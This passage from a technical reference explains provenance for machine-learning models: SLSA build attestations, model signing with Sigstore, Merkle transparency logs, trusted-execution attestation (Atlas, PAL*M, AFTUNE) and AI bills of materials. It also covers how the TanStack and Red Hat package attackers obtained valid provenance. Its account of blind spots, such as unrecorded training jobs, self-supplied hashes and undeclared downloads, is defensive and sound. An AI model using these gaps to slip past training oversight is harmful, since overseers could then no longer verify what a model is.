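      "buildType": "fine-tune/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "code": "invoice-training, branch main",
        "script": "finetune.py",
        "parentCheckpoint": "models/M1",
        "dataset": "datasets/D2",
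        "learningRate": "0.00005",
        "steps": "8000"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "C",  "digest": { "gitCommit": "7fd1..." } },
        { "name": "M1", "digest": { "sha256": "a3c0..." } },
        { "name": "D2", "digest": { "sha256": "91be..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "training-cluster/hosted" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "job-2" }
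    }
  }
}
```

The **subject** field ties the statement to particular bytes. A reader hashes the weights file and compares the result with `5e1f...`. Even at level 3, the tenant's own steps may supply this hash. SLSA accepts this because a build can always copy one of its inputs to its output, so an attacker gains nothing from a false hash that they couldn't get by copying. Readers are supposed to catch an unwanted build by looking at its code and parameters. The statement therefore links job 2 to the file M2, but only the code at C can show that job 2 trained M2 on D2.

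**Build type and external parameters.** The build type identifies a template for interpreting the parameters. Build types are often specific to one platform, and the company in the example wrote its own for fine-tuning. The external parameters are everything the researcher chose through the platform's interface.

**Resolved dependencies** are the artifacts the build needed, preferably with their hashes. The parameter `datasets/D2` is only a name, but its entry in this list has the hash of what the name referred to when job 2 read it. To trace M2 further back, a reader takes M1's hash from this list and looks for a statement whose subject has the same hash.

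The **builder identity** identifies the platform, including everyone a reader has to trust to believe the rest of the statement. The statement contains no SLSA level. Readers keep their own list of platforms and the highest level they accept for each, so they can treat a platform advertised as level 3 as level 2.

The standard fields have no place for the name of the person who started the job. SLSA deliberately does not require legal identities, and its guiding principles favour trusting code over trusting individuals. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe how Google's provenance for models binds a model to the service account that trained it, which represents an application, not a person. To find out which researcher launched job 2, a company would have to look up `job-2` in the platform's logs or add its own field.

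### Which fields must be complete

| Field | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mandatory, with a hash | The same | The same |
| Builder identity and build type | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| External parameters | Best effort | Some may be missing | Complete |
| Resolved dependencies | Best effort | Best effort, and the tenant may write them | Best effort, but the control plane must generate or verify them |
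| Job identifier and times | Optional | Optional | Optional |

A platform can meet level 3 and still issue provenance that gives a dataset's name without identifying its exact contents. At level 3 the statement must contain every external parameter, so it has to include `datasets/D2`. But the hash of D2 belongs among the resolved dependencies, where completeness is best effort. This gap is small for ordinary source code, since a commit identifier is already a hash. It matters more for datasets because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues observe, teams often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number.

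In 2024, Google was still weighing what to hash. Its options included recording only a dataset's address and encoding every record cryptographically, so that someone could later determine whether a particular example was in the training data. A single hash of D2 falls between the two, but someone who has only one invoice cannot use the hash to find out whether that invoice was in D2.

### Checking the statement

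Provenance has no protective effect until someone inspects it. To check M2, a reader takes these steps.

1. Verify the signature on the envelope and compare the subject's hash with the weights file.
2. Look up the builder in the list of trusted platforms.
3. Compare the build type and external parameters with the values expected for this model, and reject the model if there is an unexpected parameter.
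4. If desired, repeat the process for M1, D2 and C.

The third step works best for software that a project releases repeatedly from the same repository with the same script. Training is less regular because researchers change the settings between jobs. SLSA allows a parameter to vary if every value in the permitted range is safe. A company could accept any learning rate for `invoice-reader` and still require an approved dataset and parent. An exploratory job may have no expectation to compare against, in which case its provenance serves only as a record for later.

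A check can also reveal missing provenance, but only if someone has the file. If M3 reaches a deployment system that requires provenance, the system can refuse it. SLSA levels apply to individual artifacts, so a company can have level 3 provenance for every released model without knowing what share of all its jobs have provenance.

### What a level leaves out

A SLSA Build level covers one build and not its dependencies. M2 could be at level 3 even if someone trained M1 on a workstation with no provenance. The level would then support the claim that job 2 started from a file with M1's hash, but not that M1 came from B and D1. The specification limits levels this way because, if a level required all dependencies to meet it too, nobody could reach it until the earliest suppliers had, and a company would have to begin with the components that pose the least risk. Google learned this while deploying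 other security controls.

A reader can apply the levels recursively, from M2 to M1 and then to B. Eventually the reader reaches something without provenance, perhaps B itself, if another organisation released it without a statement. According to the specification, a rule for when to stop is almost always necessary.

SLSA also defines a verification summary, a signed statement that a named verifier has checked an artifact against a policy. It can include a count of dependencies at each level, for instance one at level 2 and two at level 0. If the verifier leaves out the counts, it makes no claim about the dependencies. An AI developer could use a summary to assure customers about M2 without telling them what was in D2. Customers have to trust the verifier, since a summary does not protect against a malicious insider at the verifier.

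The list of resolved dependencies may be incomplete at every current level. Suppose `finetune.py` downloads a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model) or asks another model to label some examples. The tokenizer and the labeling model both affect M2 and should be on the list, but the control plane may not see them. Level 3 requires that no build influence another and that the platform protect its own keys, but it does not forbid network access or require the platform to prevent a tenant from doing something risky.

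The omission is partly a consequence of making provenance trustworthy. According to the specification, provenance is coarse in practice because the control plane produces it from outside the build. A program inside the training script could list far more, but the researcher controls that program. The first draft of SLSA had a level 4, which required a complete list of dependencies and prohibited builds from using anything else. Version 1.0 left this level out, and version 1.2 mentions it only as a possible future addition. For someone who asks whether M2 learned from a certain dataset, a level 3 statement that lists D2 is therefore good evidence that job 2 obtained D2, but the absence of another dataset from the list is weak evidence that job 2 did not use it.

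SLSA aims to reduce the risk from insiders "within an organization you trust" and does not address a producer that intentionally makes malicious software. Provenance for open-source software can at least lead outsiders to the code, where they may notice something wrong, but the specification offers no solution to a malicious producer of closed software. Most of the training code and data at leading AI companies is private, and a company that operates its own cluster is both the producer and the build platform. Its managers can use signed provenance to check on researchers, but a regulator who suspects the company itself would need evidence from outside the company's control.

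### Training as a build

Chaudhuri and colleagues map training directly onto this scheme. The training job is the build, the model is the package, and the framework, model code and datasets are the sources and dependencies. Each later processing step is another build. Quantisation, for example, stores weights at lower precision to reduce the computing power a model needs, and produces a new file with a new hash. If the company quantises M2 before deployment, M2's provenance no longer matches the deployed file, and a second statement has to link that file to M2.

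Google began releasing open-source work on applying SLSA to AI in 2023 and was still adopting the SLSA format for its own models in April 2024. Binding each model to the account that trained it would let Google check all its models against the expected signing keys, so that an insider could not overwrite the weights undetected. This covers the integrity of the finished file, and listing everything that went into the file was a further goal. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered the higher SLSA levels particularly hard to reach for models. The features of training they identified conflict with specific requirements of the specification.

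Even SLSA level 1 requires a consistent build process, so that others know what a correct build looks like. Software teams usually have one, because a script compiles every release in the same way. A researcher who trains a model for a day, looks at the results, filters the data and continues by hand has no single process to describe. These steps may also take place on several systems. A platform could issue a provenance statement for each step, but the model's history would be complete only if every step took place on a platform that issues them.

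A developer who finds a fault in an ordinary software release can fix the build script and rebuild within minutes or hours. Training a model may take weeks and cost a great deal, so a company will seldom repeat it just to get better provenance. Retraining would not confirm the original provenance anyway, because the weights would differ. Length also complicates isolation. SLSA level 3 requires every build to start in a fresh environment that no earlier build has influenced, but a training job that crashes and resumes from its last checkpoint depends on the earlier attempt by design. A company could treat each attempt as a separate build with the checkpoint as a dependency, but a single training effort would then produce a chain of provenance statements.

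**Data or code added to a running job.** Adding data or code to a running job avoids the expense of starting again, but it is hard to reconcile with level 3. At that level, the external parameters must include every way an outsider influenced the build, and a platform may not open a service that allows remote influence unless the provenance captures those interactions. In a comparable case from the specification, a project owner logs in to a running build to debug it. The login and the owner's actions would have to appear among the external parameters, where a reader could see that they were unexpected. A training platform at level 3 would likewise have to record every batch of data that a researcher adds during the run.

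Hosted build systems use sandboxes to keep tenants apart, but sandboxing is harder to apply to training because training relies on specialised hardware. For a large model, the build environment in SLSA's sense is all the machines that work on the job. If a team caches a prepared dataset for later jobs, SLSA level 3 requires that no job be able to put false entries into the cache for another job to read.

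SLSA version 1.2, released after Google's paper, added the Source track but has no track for datasets or training. The OpenSSF's ORBIT working group works on interoperability between different kinds of attestation, such as build provenance, code reviews and component inventories. This is relevant to M2 because its history spans several steps and systems, which a single provenance statement cannot fully describe.

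### Valid provenance on malicious packages

An attack on TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries distributed through the public registry npm, tested the limits of signed provenance on ordinary software. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, according to SLSA's analysis, *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The malicious code then spread by itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

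The TanStack files had valid provenance because the attackers ran their own code inside the project's legitimate release process and used that process's identity. They did this without forging a signature or breaking the cryptography. The signed statements listed the correct builder, repository and release script, and nobody could distinguish them from the statements on genuine packages.

The provenance showed where the files came from, which ruled out that the attackers had built them elsewhere and uploaded them under TanStack's name, but it did not show that the platform had run the code the maintainers intended. A reader who compared the builder, repository and script with the expected values would have accepted every file.

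Several reports described the provenance as level 3. The SLSA project corrected this, explaining that npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, which does not require isolation between builds. The attack worked because one automated process could influence a later one through a shared cache, and because code inside the build could access the signing identity. A level 3 platform must prevent both. The project has an interest in defending its levels, but the requirements it cites are in the specification and closely match the attack. It also acknowledges that, even at level 3, an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can obtain provenance that meets every expectation, and that the unsafe setting that let the attackers in was outside SLSA's scope.

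SLSA's analysis also identified a warning sign outside the provenance. The release jobs that published the malicious files had failed because one of the project's own tests caught a problem. Standard tools for checking provenance do not look at whether a job succeeded, but an alert for packages published during failed jobs could have exposed the attack within minutes. A similar alert would raise more false alarms for training, where jobs often crash after saving usable checkpoints.

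In a second case, on 1 June 2026, attackers compromised a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published at least 32 malicious packages, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team. Together the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. The code had bypassed review, but the packages had valid SLSA provenance because Red Hat's own release system had built them. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* adds that the attackers worked from short-lived branches and never touched the protections on the main branch.

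Unlike the TanStack attack, this one left a discrepancy that provenance can reveal. SLSA lists building from an unofficial branch as a threat and recommends rejecting any package whose code is not part of the expected branch. If the statements recorded the branch, as TanStack's did, a reader could have found the mismatch by comparing it with the expected one. The readers' tools evidently treated a valid signature from the right organisation as enough.

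The Red Hat case is closer to job 2, because the platform saw an employee with legitimate access. If the code for M2 had come from an unreviewed branch of `invoice-training`, the statement would still have had a valid signature and the right builder. The company could have caught the problem from the branch name under `externalParameters`, provided it had decided beforehand which branches could produce a model and checked the field before using M2.

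## Model signatures, public logs and attested hardware

A provenance statement describes a job, but most people who use a model see only its files. They download a directory from a model hub, a service that stores and distributes models. A model signature lets them check whether that directory holds what the developer published.

### Signing a model file by file

Hugging Face, a large model hub, already let developers sign their uploads with GPG, an older signing tool, but few did. Chaudhuri and colleagues suspected that the work of managing keys and the slower uploads put them off. The OpenSSF's AI working group later produced a signing library and a common format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which treats a model as a bundle of files. In the example, the company signs and publishes M2 as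 follows.

1. The library computes a hash of every file in the model's directory.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The signer signs the whole manifest once.
4. The library saves the result as a separate signature file, so nobody has to modify or repackage the model.

```
Manifest for M2
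  weights.safetensors    5e1f...
  config.json            c27a...
  tokenizer.json         08d4...
Signature over the manifest
```

Before loading M2, a user runs the same library to check the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest. The check fails if either the tokenizer or the weights have changed, since a change to either can alter what the model does. It covers only the files that the user includes. IBM signs models in its Granite family, and its *signature verification* instructions tell users to exclude the directory where Git stores its own data and to make sure they have not added, removed or modified any other file.

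The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate from the company's own authority, or Sigstore, a set of services that ties signatures to login identities. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider and receives a token. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that connects the identity to a new key. The signer therefore has no permanent key to protect, which removes much of the labour that GPG required. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the two commands, shown here in slightly simplified form:

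```
model_signing sign M2/

model_signing verify M2/ --signature M2.sig \
    --identity RELEASE_ACCOUNT --identity_provider LOGIN_SERVICE
```

In the second command, the user states whose signature to expect. Anyone with an account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so the check is useful only if the user knows that `RELEASE_ACCOUNT` belongs to the company.

### What the signature covers

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key or identity signed these exact files. It does not show how M2 was made, because the manifest has no entry for D2, M1 or job 2. A reader who also has the provenance statement from the previous section can link it to the manifest through the weights hash `5e1f...`, which appears in both. M3 could also carry a valid signature without any mention of B.

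The time of signing also limits what a signature covers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle that automatically signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity. This takes no extra effort from developers, but the signature doesn't cover what happened to the weights between training and upload. When Google announced the library's first stable version, it recommended signing during training and verifying before every later use, including when another training job starts from the model. Sigstore can issue certificates to automated workloads as well as to people, so the account that runs job 2 could sign M2 itself. Google said this approach protects users "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

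The format has an optional section for annotations, and Maruseac and colleagues hoped to use it for information such as training data sources, model version and hardware. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a fuller set of signed claims about training. They cover the data and how the job sampled it, the training code, software environment, settings, accelerator type, and run details such as times and a checksum of the logs. Each claim includes the hash of the finished model, so nobody can reuse the claim for a different file. As with any attestation, a valid signature does not show that the claims are true.

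### A public log as a Merkle tree

A signature cannot show that another signature has been removed, so Sigstore records each signing event in a transparency log, a public list to which its operator should only ever add entries. A Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes, lets readers check without downloading the whole list that the operator has only added entries.

Take a log with four entries, the third of which records the signature on M2. H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

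```
a = H(entry 1)    b = H(entry 2)    c = H(entry 3)    d = H(entry 4)
e = H(a, b)       f = H(c, d)
root = H(e, f)
```

The operator signs and publishes the root. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the reader an **inclusion proof** consisting of two hashes, d and e. The reader hashes entry 3 to get c, combines c with d to get f, combines e with f, and compares the result with the root. The reader does not need entries 1, 2 or 4. If the operator had changed entry 3 after computing the root, the comparison would fail.

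An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root. Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so the proof grows slowly as the log grows. Nineteen levels hold 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries and twenty hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so a proof in a log of 1,000,000 entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Some of the newest entries need fewer hashes because the last part of the tree is incomplete.

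A **consistency proof** shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier version. Suppose entries 5 and 6 arrive.

```
g = H( H(entry 5), H(entry 6) )
new root = H(root, g)
```

A reader who kept the old root needs only g to check the new root, which should equal the old root combined with g. If the operator had removed or rewritten entry 2 in the meantime, the first four entries would no longer produce the old root, and the operator could not find a substitute for g that passed this check without breaking the hash function.

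This protection requires somebody to have kept the old root. An operator could also maintain two internally consistent logs and show them to different people. Google stated that public logging rules out such "split-view" attacks, so that every user gets the same model, but this holds only if users, or independent monitors acting for them, compare the roots they receive. This matters more when a company uses a private Sigstore instance, which the OMS format allows, because the company then operates the log that is supposed to expose its own changes.

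Signers have to watch the log too. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises them to look for unexpected entries under their identity. If an attacker took over the release account and signed an altered copy of M2, the log would contain an entry the company could not explain.

Neither kind of proof helps with job 3. If nobody signs M3, the log has no entry for it, and every inclusion and consistency proof still succeeds. An investigator who has the file can hash it and search the log. Finding nothing shows that nobody logged a signature for that file, which may be normal in a company that signs only its released models. Without the file, the investigator has no hash to search for. The log extends integrity from one record to a whole collection but does not improve coverage.

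### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Like SLSA level 3, Google's approach assumes trustworthy infrastructure, so it doesn't protect against the people who operate the machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on it. Software inside can keep its data secret and unaltered even if someone controls the operating system outside, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). Early versions protected a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, protect an entire virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system, so developers can move existing training code into it with few changes.

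Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is inside. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with TDX. The steps for job 2 are as follows.

1. The processor computes a hash of the virtual machine's software as the machine starts. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The person who wants proof sends a challenge, a fresh value that prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
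3. The software inside executes job 2. It then passes the processor the challenge and the hashes of the job's inputs and outputs.
4. The processor combines these with the measurement in a report. A separate protected component signs the report with a key that the machine's operator cannot reach.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement with a reference value for software the verifier trusts.

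A graphics processor (GPU) with its own protected mode supplies a second attestation, and the virtual machine connects to the GPU over an encrypted channel. The verifier then has evidence that specific software handled specific files on genuine hardware.

The measurement is only a hash, so it helps only a verifier who has inspected the software behind it or trusts someone who has. If that software runs any script a researcher supplies, the verifier also needs the script's hash. The verifier has to trust the chip makers instead of the cluster's administrators.

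Physical access is a harder problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks in which somebody taps the memory connections or swaps a GPU, and they leave side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues) to other defences. These exclusions are reasonable for a customer renting a machine from a cloud company that has a reputation to lose. They matter more when a regulator wants evidence about an AI company that owns its data centre, because that company has physical access to the machines.

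### Atlas

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combined the techniques described so far into a framework covering a model's entire history. All three worked at Intel Labs, and their prototype uses Intel's TDX. They intended the framework for models that pass through several organisations. For example, one company might prepare the data, rent another's platform for training and publish the result on a hub.

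Atlas has two core components. The **transparency service** collects and stores the records. An attestation client on each training platform hashes everything that enters or leaves a pipeline and observes how the pipeline changes the data or weights. The pipeline runs inside a TEE. When it finishes, the client signs a record with a key generated in the TEE and sends it to an append-only log. The **verification service** checks those records for users and later pipelines. It first checks who signed a record and whether the hashes match the known good values, then whether the pipeline ran as expected, and finally the model's ancestry as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

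The records form a chain because each contains the hashes of its inputs' records. If job 2 ran under Atlas, its record would contain the hash of job 1's record, and a verifier could follow the chain from M2 to M1 and on to B and D1. With SLSA provenance, readers have to find the earlier statement themselves.

| Party | How Atlas treats it | Reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training platforms and hubs | Untrusted | Insiders or outside attackers may poison data, swap files or attach the wrong signature |
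| Producers of models and datasets | Untrusted | They may omit or misstate what they used, and may collude with a platform |
| Transparency and verification services | Trusted | They implement the checks correctly and keep accurate reference values |
| Model users | Trusted | Attacks through queries to a finished model are out of scope |
| Hardware and cryptography | Trusted | They work as designed; physical and side-channel attacks are out of scope |

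Atlas has a wider threat model than SLSA because it does not assume an honest producer, but it depends on an independent party operating the log. Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors as well as independent parties to operate logs, and a vendor that ran its own would be both an untrusted producer and a trusted recorder.

Two of the seven design requirements are that every transformation of a model must be attested with an authenticated record and that verifiers can detect missing or out-of-order steps. Atlas meets these requirements for work that passes through its client. The prototype attaches to Kubeflow Pipelines and uses Kubeflow's metadata to track which steps produced which artifacts, so its records are captured lineage with much stronger protection against later changes.

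Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning a BERT language model and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They built the reranker from two base models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B, on Intel processors. The prototype made training less than 8% longer in all cases, mostly because of the time spent writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. They called these measurements preliminary and planned more extensive tests. The prototype did not attest GPUs or support training spread over several TEEs, so these figures are of little use for estimating the overhead of covering a large language model.

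### When a job takes place outside the attested system

If jobs 1 and 2 run under Atlas and job 3 runs elsewhere on the cluster, the client writes no record of job 3, and the log remains consistent. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the log makes intentional omissions detectable, but it cannot reveal an entire job that the client did not observe. Their claim is plausible when a producer fails to declare an input that an attested pipeline read, because the client hashed that input.

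The gap becomes visible if someone checks M3. A deployment system could refuse M3 for lack of records, as with SLSA provenance. If an attested job used M3 as its starting point, the new model's record would contain M3's hash, but a verifier following the chain would find no record of how M3 was made. A verifier whose policy traces only one step back would accept the new model. A verifier whose policy requires an unbroken chain to an approved base checkpoint would reject it, even if M3 had an innocent history. If M3 stays on an internal disk, no such check takes place.

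Detecting a missing step also depends on knowing which steps to expect. A verifier who knows that every release must pass through a data-cleaning job will notice when that job's record is missing, but has no reason to look for the record of an exploratory job they don't know about.

### Attested and confidential training in 2026

Atlas did not protect the GPU, where most training happens. Work published in 2026 partly addressed this. Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M, which attests training on a protected GPU. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that keeps training on ordinary GPUs and uses a TEE to check samples of the work afterwards. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the performance overhead of protected hardware at a larger scale.

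| Work | Training measured | Protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch; fine-tuning of three models with about 4 to 8 billion | Intel TDX with one NVIDIA H100 | Up to about 6% for GPT-2; up to about 2% for fine-tuning |
| Jin and colleagues | Fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B | Ordinary training, with later checks in a TEE | 18–36% for 8 billion parameters; 11–28% for 14 billion |
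| Asad and Grunseid | Two in-house models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | Intel TDX with eight NVIDIA B200s | 10–13%; 24% with 8-bit arithmetic |

The percentages have different baselines. Chantasantitam and colleagues compared PAL\*M with the same job in a TDX machine without their measurements, so their figures leave out the overhead of TDX itself. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protected mode but not of attestation. A company that used both would incur both overheads, and neither team measured the combination.

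**PAL\*M** comes closest to attesting lineage as this reference defines it. For a fine-tuning job such as job 2, the signed evidence contains hashes of the parent model, the tokenizer, the settings, the dataset and the resulting model. The attested software computes these hashes itself, whereas in SLSA provenance a researcher's code may supply the hash of the output. A verifier who has inspected the attested software can also see whether it would read any other data, so a dataset's absence from the evidence is a better sign that the job did not use it than its absence from an ordinary provenance statement.

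Large datasets posed a difficulty. They do not fit in protected memory, so the job reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them. Somebody who controls the disk could show one version of the dataset to the hashing step and another to the training step. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the job reads it. Training reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash every time, so Chantasantitam and colleagues used a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order:

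```
dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × ... × h(record n, n)   mod q
```

Here h turns a record and its position in the dataset into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, and including the position exposes an attempt to swap records. A record that the job reads three times contributes its factor three times. Computing the product adds about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record. This is minor in fine-tuning, where the computation for one record took roughly 200 to 380 milliseconds, but it made data preparation, which needs only about 4 milliseconds per record, about 60% slower.

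Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with protection switched on and off. Protection barely slowed the calculations on each GPU. The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results when they share a model. With 8-bit arithmetic the calculations finish sooner, so the encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of the time. They assumed the hardware's security guarantees held without testing them.

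Their results are more encouraging than the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which warns of substantial overhead for data-intensive training. But all eight GPUs were in one machine. Large training jobs use many machines and rely on direct transfers between GPUs and the network, which the protected mode blocks on this hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues also left attested training across several machines for future work.

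**AFTUNE** lets a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model, but never receives the weights, check the training without protected GPUs. The provider trains on normal hardware but divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. It stores the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer chooses some blocks at random only after training ends. A TEE on the provider's side then repeats the calculations for those blocks and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Repeating only short segments avoids the problem that a full rerun of training gives different weights.

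If a provider tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of all blocks, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

```
P = 1 − (1 − π)^k
```

Jin and colleagues take an example with 1,401 poisoned training examples, which would affect at least 22 input blocks. Checking 10% of the input blocks would detect the poisoning with probability 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%. Small changes are harder to catch. If a provider altered 10% of the model's parameters in a single step, checking half of all blocks would find it only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the block size. A customer can remove the uncertainty by checking every block, but this takes more computation. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the stored values took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

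*Towards TEE-Certified DP* divides the work similarly for differentially private training, which adds random noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person's data. The TEE generates the noise, updates the model and recomputes random samples of the GPU's work.

AFTUNE's guarantee applies to a job that the customer and provider have agreed on. The customer supplies the dataset and settings, and the provider has published a hash of the base model, so both know that the job exists and what it should contain. Random checks can then show whether the provider did that job honestly. They cannot detect a second job that the provider started from the same base model for its own purposes, because the provider would not have sent the customer any hashes to sample.

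## AI bills of materials

A company that buys an invoice-reading application built on M2 wants to know what is in the product. For ordinary software, this information usually comes from a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components and the components inside those. If an application uses a login library that relies on an encryption library, the SBOM lists both. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with 17 partner bodies, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients.

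An ordinary SBOM for the invoice application would list the libraries that load and run M2, and might list the weights as a component with a name, a version and a hash. It would omit M2's training data and parent checkpoint, which the company doesn't ship but which could be the source of many of M2's faults. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which official texts call an SBOM for AI, adds entries for models, datasets and the links between them.

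### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, a joint body of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in collaboration with the European Commission. The document defines 50 pieces of information, called elements, in seven clusters. These supplement the elements in a general SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | Subject |
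|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The document itself |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole, its components and how data moves through it |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system, how its producers trained it, and its limits |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The data that developers used at any stage of a model's life |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software that runs the system, and a link to a bill of materials for the hardware |
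| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Three of the clusters bear on lineage. The next table lists all their elements, with what the company might write for M2.

| Elements | Entry for M2 |
|---|---|
| **Document:** author, author signature | The company, and its signature over the bill |
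| Tool name, tool version, generation context | The generator, and the stage at which it collected the data |
| Version, timestamp, format name, format version | First version, its date, and the file format |
| Dependency relationship | M2 derives from M1 |
| **Model:** name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer | M2, a unique identifier, version 2, its date, the company |
| Description | Reads invoices; weak on handwriting; fine-tuned from M1 |
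| Hash value, hash algorithm | `5e1f...`, SHA-256 |
| Properties, input-output properties | Architecture, size and settings; invoices in, dates and amounts out |
| Training properties, external references | A link to the model's documentation |
| Licence | The company's terms |
| **Dataset:** name, identifier, description, content | D2, its address, "fine-tuning", invoice records |
| Hash | `91be...` |
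| Provenance | Who collected the invoices and how, cleaning and labelling steps |
| Statistical properties, sensitivity | Averages and ranges; contains customers' personal data |
| Dependency relationship, licence | The labelling tool, the raw collection behind D2, and terms of use |

The document elements help a reader decide how far to trust the rest of the bill. The author is whoever operated the tool that made the bill, and may not be the model's producer. An outside firm, for example, could examine M2 and write a bill without the company's help. The generation context records whether the author made the bill before, during or after the build. An "after build" bill for M2 could come from someone who never saw job 2.

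No element is named "parent model". The closest is the model description, which covers capabilities, known limitations and lineage. The predecessor model used for fine-tuning or distillation appears only as an example, alongside known derivative models, and the working group calls its examples illustrative. A description that gives M2's purpose but omits M1 would fall short of the element's definition, which mentions lineage. But the element is free text, so an automated checker would probably count it as filled.

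The dependency relationship in the document cluster is a better place to record M1. It covers a component that includes another or is "largely derived from" another. The working group had altered copies of software in mind, but the wording also fits a fine-tuned checkpoint such as M2. It fits distillation less well, since the small model need not contain any of the large model's weights, and an author could reasonably mention the large model only in the description. The company can use a similar element for datasets to link a cleaned dataset to the raw collection it came from.

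An author who has no access to a model's files should mark its hash as unknown, and should do the same for the version if the producer gives none. This is sensible for a product that calls another company's model over the internet, but it weakens the lineage record, because a parent with a name but no hash or version could be any of several checkpoints. Even when a hash is given, a reader has to find out which file to compare, because the working group's examples allow a hash of the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts".

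The elements are voluntary, and the working group states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. The law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the elements with parallel obligations under the EU AI Act, which will bind companies once they take effect.

### The general elements of July 2026

On 29 July 2026 CISA and its partners replaced the minimum elements for SBOMs that the US government published in 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that the new elements apply to AI software. They consist of 17 data fields and six practices, none specific to AI. They differ from the G7 elements, which matters for a company that wants to follow both.

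| Subject | G7 elements, May 2026 | General elements, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between components | Inclusion or derivation | One component is necessary for the other to operate |
| Producer | May list several, such as the companies that pre-trained and fine-tuned a model | One organisation per component |
| Training data | A cluster of its own | No field; authors may leave out files that are not code |
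| Missing values | Mark certain fields, such as a model's hash or version, as unknown | For every required field, state whether the value is unknown or withheld |
| Extent of the list | No rule of its own | All components, including indirect ones |

By the general definition, M1 and D2 are not dependencies of M2, because M2 works without them. CISA and its partners deliberately limited the definition to the minimum an organisation needs to monitor a component's risks. This suits a library, which can harm a product only while it is part of that product, but a checkpoint can pass a hidden flaw to its descendants and then be deleted.

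In 2021, an SBOM had to list only the top level of components. It should now be complete enough that if a component isn't listed, a customer can conclude that a newly reported flaw in it doesn't affect them. CISA calls this rule "coverage", but it concerns how much of one product a bill lists, which is field completeness, not the share of a company's jobs that have records.

The rule also does not come with a test. CISA and its partners put checks of accuracy and completeness outside the scope of the minimum elements. They suggest that recipients use binary analysis tools, which examine finished programs, to find components the author left out. These tools can recognise a familiar library inside a program, but they would have nothing to match for D2, because it is not a file inside M2.

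Under the rule on missing values, the company could write that it is withholding the source of D2 and that it doesn't know what data the makers of B used. A customer could then press for the source of D2 and accept that the data used for B is unknown. The company should have a process for answering questions about security-related information it has removed, and a customer may treat a bill as incomplete if essential component data is missing on purpose. But the rule covers only required fields, and the general elements don't require training data, so a company following only those elements could omit it without saying so. Under either set of elements, authors can declare only the gaps they know about. If `finetune.py` downloaded a word list without anyone noticing, the bill would neither list it nor mark it unknown.

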